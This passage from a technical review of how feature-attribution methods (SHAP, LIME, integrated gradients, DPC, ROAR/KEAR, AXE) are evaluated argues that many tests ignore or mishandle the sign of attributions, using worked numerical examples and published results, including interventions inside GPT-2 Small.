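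The gradient scores almost perfectly because it is the slope, and the test measures something almost exactly proportional to the slope. Over a step of 0.01, the change in output is very nearly the slope times 0.01. Integrated gradients, DeepLIFT, KernelSHAP and LIME all used zero as the reference or the value for an absent feature, so they measured the effects of features relative to zero rather than the effect of a small step.

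Slopes and contributions relative to zero can differ widely. For the first two terms of the rule at x₁ = 0.9 and x₂ = 0.1, the slopes are 0.12 and 0.39, so x₂ matters about three times as much as x₁. The contributions relative to zero are 0.49 and 0.04, so x₁ matters about twelve times as much as x₂. If we scale both pairs to sum to 1, their similarity is only 0.31, although all four numbers are exact. A score of 0.6 on this test therefore does not show that a method misdescribed the network.

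The framework could test signs, since the true score is negative whenever a step down raises the output, but the published experiments do not test them. All three weights in the tabular rule are positive and the sine rises throughout the range from 0 to 1, so no feature should have a negative effect if the network has learned the rule. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues also take the absolute value of the gradient. Their second measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, contains the logarithm of the ratio between the true score and the explanation's score. If the two scores have opposite signs, the ratio is negative (ignoring a tiny constant that prevents division by zero) and its logarithm is undefined. A useful test of signs would need a rule with negative effects and a measure that accepts negative scores.

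### Suppressor variables

Even with a known rule or a readable model, researchers must decide whether the right answer should describe the model or the world. The two standards differ most clearly for a suppressor variable, which has no association with the target but improves the prediction by correcting another feature.

Suppose a model predicts the weight of a truck's cargo from the weight of the loaded truck and the weight of the empty truck. The right formula is loaded weight minus empty weight, so the empty weight has a coefficient of −1 in the model. If heavy and light trucks carry the same cargo on average, the empty weight alone does not help predict the cargo's weight. It is still indispensable, because a high loaded weight can come from either heavy cargo or a heavy truck.

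For example, a truck might weigh 12 tonnes empty and 17 tonnes loaded, when the averages are 10 and 15. The model correctly predicts a cargo of 5 tonnes, which is also the average. Under the interventional rule, the loaded weight scores +2 and the empty weight −2. The −2 means that the model subtracts the extra 2 tonnes of empty weight. It does not show that heavier trucks carry less, which is false.

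The conditional rule gives the empty weight a nonzero score even though it takes correlations into account. Suppose the cargo and the empty weight are independent and normally distributed with equal spread. Knowing only the empty weight, we still expect 5 tonnes of cargo. Knowing only that the loaded truck weighs 17 tonnes, we expect 6, because half of the extra 2 tonnes is probably cargo. Also knowing the empty weight lowers this to 5. The Shapley value of the empty weight is therefore ½ · 0 + ½ · (5 − 6) = −0.5, and that of the loaded weight is +0.5.

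A test that defines importance as association with the target would mark both −2 and −0.5 as errors, since its correct answer for the empty weight is zero, while a test based on the model's weights would mark zero as an error. The negative sign is correct for a user who wants to know which columns the model relies on, or what happens if a clerk enters the wrong empty weight. But any non-zero score for a suppressor could lead a scientist looking for causes or signs of a disease in patient data to investigate the wrong variable.

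Agarwal and colleagues' clusters and Miró-Nicolau and colleagues' grid avoid this problem because their features are independent, and in a linear model a suppressor must be correlated with the feature it corrects. Independent features make the built-in answer clearer, but the tests cannot show how a method treats suppressors, which may well occur in real data.

### How the scoring can hide a wrong sign

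Even if everyone agrees on the true scores, the measure of similarity may ignore signs. Suppose the true scores of three features are 0.50, 0.05 and −0.30. The table compares four explanations with these scores. The table's rank correlation uses absolute values, as in the study of 20 data sets.

| Explanation | Cosine similarity | Rank correlation | Sign agreement, all three | Sign agreement, top two |
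|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 0.50, −0.05, −0.30 | 0.99 | 1.0 | ⅔ | 1 |
| B: 0.30, 0.20, −0.10 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 1 | ½ |
| C: −0.50, 0.05, −0.30 | −0.46 | 1.0 | ⅔ | ½ |
| D: −0.50, −0.05, 0.30 | −1.00 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |

A scores higher than B on both cosine similarity and rank correlation, even though A has a wrong sign and B has none. The error barely lowers A's cosine similarity because the feature with the wrong sign has such a small score. Even D, which has every sign wrong, has a perfect rank correlation.

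Rahnama argues that rank-based measures suit tabular data because users see features sorted by importance. That is a good reason to check the order, but users also see the sign of each attribution. A lender who received explanation D would see the right features in the right order but would believe that each one had the opposite of its true effect.

Sign agreement also has weaknesses. B scores higher than A over all three features. Over the top two, A scores higher, because A's error is in the third feature, while B has the wrong feature in second place. A and C get the same score over all three features, although A is wrong about the least important feature and C about the most important one.

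A researcher could instead weight each sign by the size of the true score. A then gets 0.80/0.85 = 0.94, B gets 1, C gets 0.41 and D gets 0. This weighting distinguishes harmless errors from serious ones, but it ignores B's errors about size. The weights come from the true scores, so they depend on the choice of slope, additive term or reference used to define those scores.

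## Tests that do without a right answer

For most models in use, nobody can read the true scores from the parameters or build them into the data. Researchers therefore judge an explanation by its consequences, for example by deleting a feature that it ranks highly and seeing how the output changes. Most such tests avoid the blame problem because they query the trained model itself. They also improve on common practice. Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025) report in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* that a third of about 300 papers proposing an explanation method supported it only with anecdotes. LIME has a built-in check, the fit of its linear model, but in Patel's experiment this fit hardly changed when the scores changed.

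### Deleting a feature

A deletion test replaces a feature's value and measures how much the output changes. OpenXAI includes two measures of this kind. PGI (prediction gap on important features) adds random noise to the features with the largest scores and averages the absolute change in the output. PGU does the same for the features with the smallest scores, where a small change is a good result.

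Absolute changes do not show whether the prediction rose or fell. In the age example, noise with a standard deviation of 5 years changes the predicted risk by 0.08 on average, whether age's attribution is +0.04 or −0.10.

If a test keeps the sign of the change, its result depends on the replacement value. Replacing the 40-year-old's age with 38 lowers her risk by 0.04, and replacing it with 45 raises her risk by 0.10, so a positive score for age passes the test with 38 and fails with 45.

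Iselborn, Dembinsky and colleagues (2025), in *The Directed Prediction Change*, prove a general version of this. Suppose the scores of any set of features add up to the change in output when those features take the test's replacement values. If the ranking also stays consistent as the test proceeds, no other attribution can do better. For a linear model, integrated gradients meet this condition if their baseline is the test's replacement value. In the experiments, the plain gradient did about as well as random scores even on linear models, where it gives every slope exactly.

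Rawal and colleagues make a related argument about tests that use the scores to predict the model's outputs near the input and then measure the error. Whichever scores minimise that error are the best by definition, and computing them amounts to running an explanation method with the test's own neighbourhood. Depending on how the test draws its samples, the winner is LIME, SHAP or the gradient. (They apply this to PGI as well, but it fits less well there, because PGI uses only the ranking of the scores.)

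The neighbourhood can also be too small to distinguish a correct explanation from a wrong one. In one of Rawal and colleagues' examples, the model outputs 1 if x₁ is positive and 0 otherwise, and the input is (2, 2). Noise in x₂ never changes the output, so an explanation that wrongly ranks x₂ first has a gap of zero. For an explanation that correctly ranks x₁ first, the gap is the probability that the noise makes x₁ negative. This probability falls from 16% at a standard deviation of 2 to 2.3% at 1 and 0.003% at 0.5, where the two explanations have practically the same gap.

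Some tests described as needing no ground truth still use one. In *Towards a Unified Evaluation of Explanation Methods without Ground Truth*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019) estimate Shapley values by sampling, replacing absent pixels with the average pixel value, and treat these estimates as the standard. They compare the average score of the highest- or lowest-scoring pixels in an explanation with the average Shapley value of the same pixels. This could reveal reversed signs, but only relative to the estimated Shapley values. They answer the worry that their test favours Shapley methods by pointing out that LRP, which passes the output back through the network layer by layer, showed less bias than DeepSHAP. But that result shows that DeepSHAP approximates these Shapley values poorly, which doesn't make the standard neutral.

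### Adding direction to the test

Infidelity, an older measure, does use signs. It adds random noise to the input, multiplies each feature's change by its score to predict the change in output, and averages the squared difference from the actual change. In the age example, where the slope is 0.02 per year, a score of −0.02 has the wrong sign and gets four times the error of a score of zero. But the noise makes the measure slow and uncertain. Iselborn and colleagues found that they needed about 640 model evaluations per explanation to tell methods apart on images.

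Their alternative, Directed Prediction Change (DPC), is a deletion test corrected for direction. At each step it replaces a feature, records the signed change in output, and flips the sign of that change if the feature's move and its score have opposite signs. The result shows whether the output moved as a slope with the score's sign predicts. For the 40-year-old, a positive score now passes with either replacement, because her risk falls when her age falls to 38 and rises when it rises to 45. The Shapley value of −0.10, which is correct for a background average of 45, fails both times. DPC thus favours slopes, just as the ordinary test favours comparisons with its own reference.

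The final score compares a run that starts with the top-ranked features to one that starts with the bottom-ranked features, giving more weight to early steps. The way the test ranks features determines whether this score would expose an explanation with every sign reversed. For example, a test might lower each feature of f = 3x₁ − x₂ by 1. With the correct scores, +3 and −1, the output changes in the predicted direction for both features, so the changes count as +3 and +1, and the difference between the runs at the first step is 3 − 1 = +2. With the scores reversed to −3 and +1, both changes contradict the prediction and count as −3 and −1. If the test ranks by absolute score, x₁ still comes first, and the difference is −3 − (−1) = −2, which exposes the error. If it ranks by signed score, as the ordinary deletion test does, x₂ comes first, and the difference is −1 − (−3) = +2, the same as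 for the correct explanation.

Iselborn and colleagues tested DPC on 8,290 credit records with 20 features and on 77,227 images of skin lesions. They trained a linear model and a neural network on each data set, and evaluated seven explanation methods and some reference methods in 4,744 configurations. On the linear models, the gradient scored well above the other methods under DPC, while DeepLiftSHAP often did worse than random scores on the credit data. DPC gives the same result on every run and was about ten times as fast as Infidelity (a median of 577 seconds against 5,714 on the images).

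They validate DPC by comparing it with Infidelity. A good attribution has low Infidelity and high DPC, so the rank correlation between the two should be negative.

| Model | All methods except LIME | LIME configurations only |
|---|---|---|
| Credit, linear | −0.71 | −0.83 |
| Credit, network | −0.42 | +0.70 |
| Skin, linear | −0.57 | −0.07 |
| Skin, network | −0.42 | −0.64 |

The +0.70 has the wrong sign, and the −0.07 is close to zero. Iselborn and colleagues attribute these results to outliers and to Infidelity scores that barely differ, and conclude that these cases support DPC. They may be right, but agreement with Infidelity can't count as validation if disagreement also counts in DPC's favour.

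DPC also replaces features with their average, which may be far from the original value. In the blood sugar example, the risk is (g − 5)² and the patient has a level of 3, where the slope is −4. If the average is 8, the replacement raises her level by 5 and her risk from 4 to 9, so DPC marks the correct negative slope as wrong. Iselborn and colleagues suggest trying smaller, local changes in future work. They also report that DPC works less well on images, where each of the 20 steps changes many pixels at once and their effects can conflict.

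### Retraining after deletion

A model may behave strangely on an input with deleted features because its training data contained no such inputs. Hooker and colleagues proposed ROAR (remove and retrain) in 2019 to address this problem. ROAR deletes the highest-scoring features from every image, trains a new model on the altered images and measures its accuracy. If the explanations found the important features, accuracy should drop. For many popular methods, accuracy dropped no more than it did when features were deleted at random.

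Cai, Ardoin and colleagues trace part of this to the signs of attribution scores in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* (AAAI 2026). ROAR removes features in order of signed score, highest first, so features with negative scores remain longest, and these can reveal the class.

Suppose 100 images show stripes, 70 of them tigers and 30 of them cats. The model uses stripes as evidence for "tiger", so stripes get a positive score in the explanation of a tiger image and a negative score in that of a cat image. ROAR erases the stripes from the tigers and leaves them on the cats. All the images that still have stripes now show cats, up from 30% before, and the retrained model can use this to classify well. Under ROAR, this high accuracy counts against the explanations, even though every sign was right. Cai and colleagues (2025) use the same reasoning for their proof in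 an extended version of the paper. Once the deletion has removed a shared feature from one class, the feature's presence identifies the other class.

Even a patch of the object itself can get a negative score. Suppose three classes each have a raw output of 0, and so a probability of 33%. A patch then adds 1 to the raw output of the correct class, 2 to that of another class and nothing to the third. The correct class's probability drops to 24% even though its raw output rose, so the patch's attribution is positive for the raw output and negative for the probability.

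Their remedy, KEAR (keep and retrain), keeps the highest-scoring features and deletes the rest, so high accuracy is now a good result. At 90% deletion on three small image data sets, the gradient, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients all did worse than random under ROAR, while integrated gradients consistently came first under KEAR. But the stripes leak information under KEAR as well, because they stay on the tigers and are deleted from the cats. Stripes then identify a tiger with certainty, and the explanations get credit for the resulting accuracy.

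These two tests do respond to signs. Reversing the sign of every score reverses the ranking, so ROAR then deletes exactly the features that KEAR deletes with the original scores. In one comparison for integrated gradients, accuracy was over 20% higher with KEAR than with ROAR. Reversing every sign would swap these results, so the method would do worse on both tests. A variant called |ROAR| deletes features by absolute score. It stops the leak and brought accuracy 6% below random deletion, but it cannot detect a reversed sign. None of these tests can show whether one applicant's explanation is correct, because they evaluate a method over a whole data set.

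Retraining also takes a lot of computation, so Cai and colleagues propose adjusting only the model's last layer, using a tenth of the data and a tenth of the training passes. This is about 100 times faster than KEAR. They measure accuracy once with the highest-scoring features kept and once with the features that have the largest absolute scores deleted. The table gives the area between the two accuracy curves, and a larger area is better.

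| Data and model | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small network | 26.0 | 39.5 | 72.5 |
| CIFAR10, WideResNet | −1.4 | 5.2 | 20.0 |
| STL10, EfficientNet | −0.4 | 0.9 | 21.7 |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | 2.8 | 9.6 | 21.5 |
| ImageNet, Swin transformer | −5.0 | 14.4 | 3.3 |

Cai and colleagues take the success of integrated gradients as a sign that the tests work, because theory predicts that success. But the tests fill in deleted pixels with the same value that integrated gradients uses as its baseline, so the method and the tests again share a reference.

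They suggest that the failure on the Swin transformer may occur because effects cancel along the straight path from the baseline, as in f = (x₁ − x₂)² between (0, 0) and (1, 1), where both features score zero. They argue that averaging over other paths would reveal the features' importance, but in their own example the scores still average to zero. Changing x₁ first gives x₁ a score of +1 and x₂ a score of −1, and changing x₂ first reverses the signs.

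### Predicting the output from real cases

Rawal and colleagues avoid altered inputs altogether. They want a test whose verdict can vary with the input and with the model, and does not depend on how the model treats unrealistic inputs. Their measure, AXE, works as follows:

1. Take the n features with the largest absolute scores in the explanation of one case.
2. Find the k cases in the data that are most similar to it on those features alone.
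3. Predict the model's output for the case from its outputs for these neighbours.
4. Repeat this for every case, each with its own explanation, and report how often the prediction is right.

AXE does not use signs. Anyone could reverse every sign in a set of explanations without changing the score.

In the paper's opening example, four methods explain why a neural network classified a patient as diabetic. With four features and five neighbours, AXE gives SHAP 1.0, integrated gradients 0.8, LIME 0.6 and the gradient 0.4, and Rawal and colleagues conclude that SHAP is the most useful. SHAP gives the patient's body mass index a negative attribution, while integrated gradients gives it a positive one. AXE doesn't settle which sign is right, because SHAP would still get 1.0 if its attribution for body mass index were positive. The gap between the two methods' AXE scores also amounts to only one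 neighbour out of five.

The researchers tested whether AXE could detect manipulated explanations. They used deceptive models like the one that Ghalebikesabi and colleagues built, which rely on a protected attribute such as race or sex for real cases and on an irrelevant "foil" feature for artificial ones. They wrote honest explanations by hand, which named the protected attribute as most important, and manipulated ones, which named a foil. AXE scored the honest explanations higher for all ten deceptive models, which came from three data sets. PGI failed to do so for three models and PGU for seven. For a credit model built to fool LIME, AXE gave the honest explanations 1.00 and the foil 0.68, while PGI gave them 0.03 and 0.15.

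The task suits AXE because each model uses one attribute and ignores everything else on real cases, so that attribute predicts the output almost perfectly. Correlated features are harder for AXE to handle. Suppose a lender's model approves everyone with above-average income, and income and mortgage size have a correlation of 0.8, as in the earlier credit example. The model ignores the mortgage, but knowing only whether an applicant's mortgage is above average is enough to predict the decision correctly about 80% of the time. AXE would therefore give substantial credit to an explanation that names the mortgage, which makes it, like the conditional Shapley rule, true to the data more than to the model.

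Rawal and colleagues also object to sign agreement as a measure, calling it absurd that an explanation gets the same score whether the model's weights are 0.7 and 0.3 or 0.99 and 0.01. This would be a serious fault in a measure of importance, but the weights have the same signs in both models, so a measure of signs should give the same score.

### Comparing nearby inputs

Stability tests measure how much an attribution changes when the input changes slightly. Zhang and colleagues instead cover part of an image and compare the attribution maps, though they concede that this destroys context and so affects the scores. All these tests rely on the assumption that similar inputs should have similar explanations.

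A stable sign can still be wrong. One of Iselborn and colleagues' reference methods draws a single list of random scores and uses it for every input, so its explanations are perfectly stable but contain no information about the model. Reversing every sign in a set of explanations also leaves the result of a stability test unchanged, because the distance between two lists of scores stays the same when both change sign.

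A change of sign can be correct, as the photograph example showed. In the blood sugar example, the slope of the risk is −0.2 at a level of 4.9 and +0.2 at 5.1, while comparing with a baseline of 5 gives +0.01 at both levels. Both answers are correct, but a stability test scores the second higher. The test is most useful when other evidence shows that the model behaves the same way at both inputs, because a change of sign then points to noise or to an artefact such as LIME's bins.

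### Intervening inside a language model

A more direct check is to change a feature and compare the measured effect with the feature's score, separately for size and direction. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method for SAE Features*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) did this inside GPT-2 Small, a language model with 124 million parameters. They used a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that breaks a model's internal activity into many separate features, to get 32,768 features from the model's seventh layer.

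They trained two small classifiers, called probes, to tell positive from negative film reviews using these features. One was linear and the other was a small neural network. They used SHAP, integrated gradients and gradient × (input − baseline) to explain the probes' outputs. They then raised single features inside GPT-2 or set them to zero, and measured how this changed the model's score for "wonderful" relative to "awful" as the next word.

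The table shows rank correlations between average scores and the measured effects of raising each of 116 features at the last word. "Importance" compares absolute sizes and "direction" compares signed values. An asterisk marks results that remain significant after correction for multiple tests.

| Probe | Scores | Importance | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | SHAP (identical to the gradient-based scores) | +0.26* | −0.05 |
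| Linear | Probe weights | +0.10 | +0.41* |
| Network | SHAP | +0.28* | −0.16 |
| Network | Integrated gradients | +0.28* | −0.05 |
| Network | Gradient × (input − baseline) | +0.20 | −0.03 |

Xie and Al-Moubayed conclude that importance and direction need separate tests. For the linear probe, for example, SHAP predicted how much a feature matters but not the direction of its effect, while the weights predicted the direction but not how much the feature matters. The three attribution methods for the network also agreed with each other (0.42 to 0.80) much more than with the measured effects, so their agreement was poor evidence that they were right.

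However, SHAP is exact for a linear model, so the failure on direction does not show that it misdescribed the linear probe. As with Bensmail's averaged gene scores, the sign of an average score depends on both the feature's weight and chance differences between the explained sentences and the background sentences. Raising a feature tests only its weight, which is the slope of the probe's output with respect to that feature.

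The scores also explain the probe, while the interventions act on GPT-2, so a feature may help the probe recognise a good review without making GPT-2 more likely to write "wonderful".

The results for single sentences fit this account. In each of 100 sentences, Xie and Al-Moubayed set features to zero one at a time and compared the effects with the SHAP scores for that sentence and with the averages. The figures below cover only features that were active in the sentence, because setting an inactive feature to zero has no effect.

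| Probe | Importance, sentence's own scores | Importance, average scores | Direction, sentence's own scores | Direction, average scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | +0.20 | +0.29 | +0.14 | −0.31 |
| Network | +0.08 | +0.37 | +0.09 | −0.44 |

In about nine sentences out of ten, the sentence's own scores matched the measured direction better than the average scores did. But their correlations with the measured direction are weak, and most of the gap arises because the average scores tend to give the wrong direction. One possible reason is that a few strong activations among the 100 background sentences can raise a feature's background average, which gives the feature a large average score with the opposite sign to its weight.

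Most of the study's other tests found nothing reliable. The researchers repeated the comparison with ten random draws of 20 features each, and after correction none of the 80 tests for the linear probe or the 70 for the network were significant. This is weak evidence that there is no effect, because with 20 features a rank correlation must reach about 0.45 to be significant even without correction, and the average correlations the researchers list over the ten draws were at most 0.32.

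They also checked the measurement on sentences where they knew the direction. Deleting the only emotional word from a sentence should move GPT-2's preference away from that word's sentiment, and adding "it was" plus such a word should move it towards that sentiment. The preference moved as expected in 77% of the deletions and 70% of the additions. These figures describe the measurement's accuracy, not SHAP's. SHAP had to find the features that the edit had changed, which is a question of importance. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.79 for additions and 0.52 for deletions.

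If the measurement is wrong as often for single features as for whole words, a method that gets every sign right would match it only about 70 to 77% of the time.
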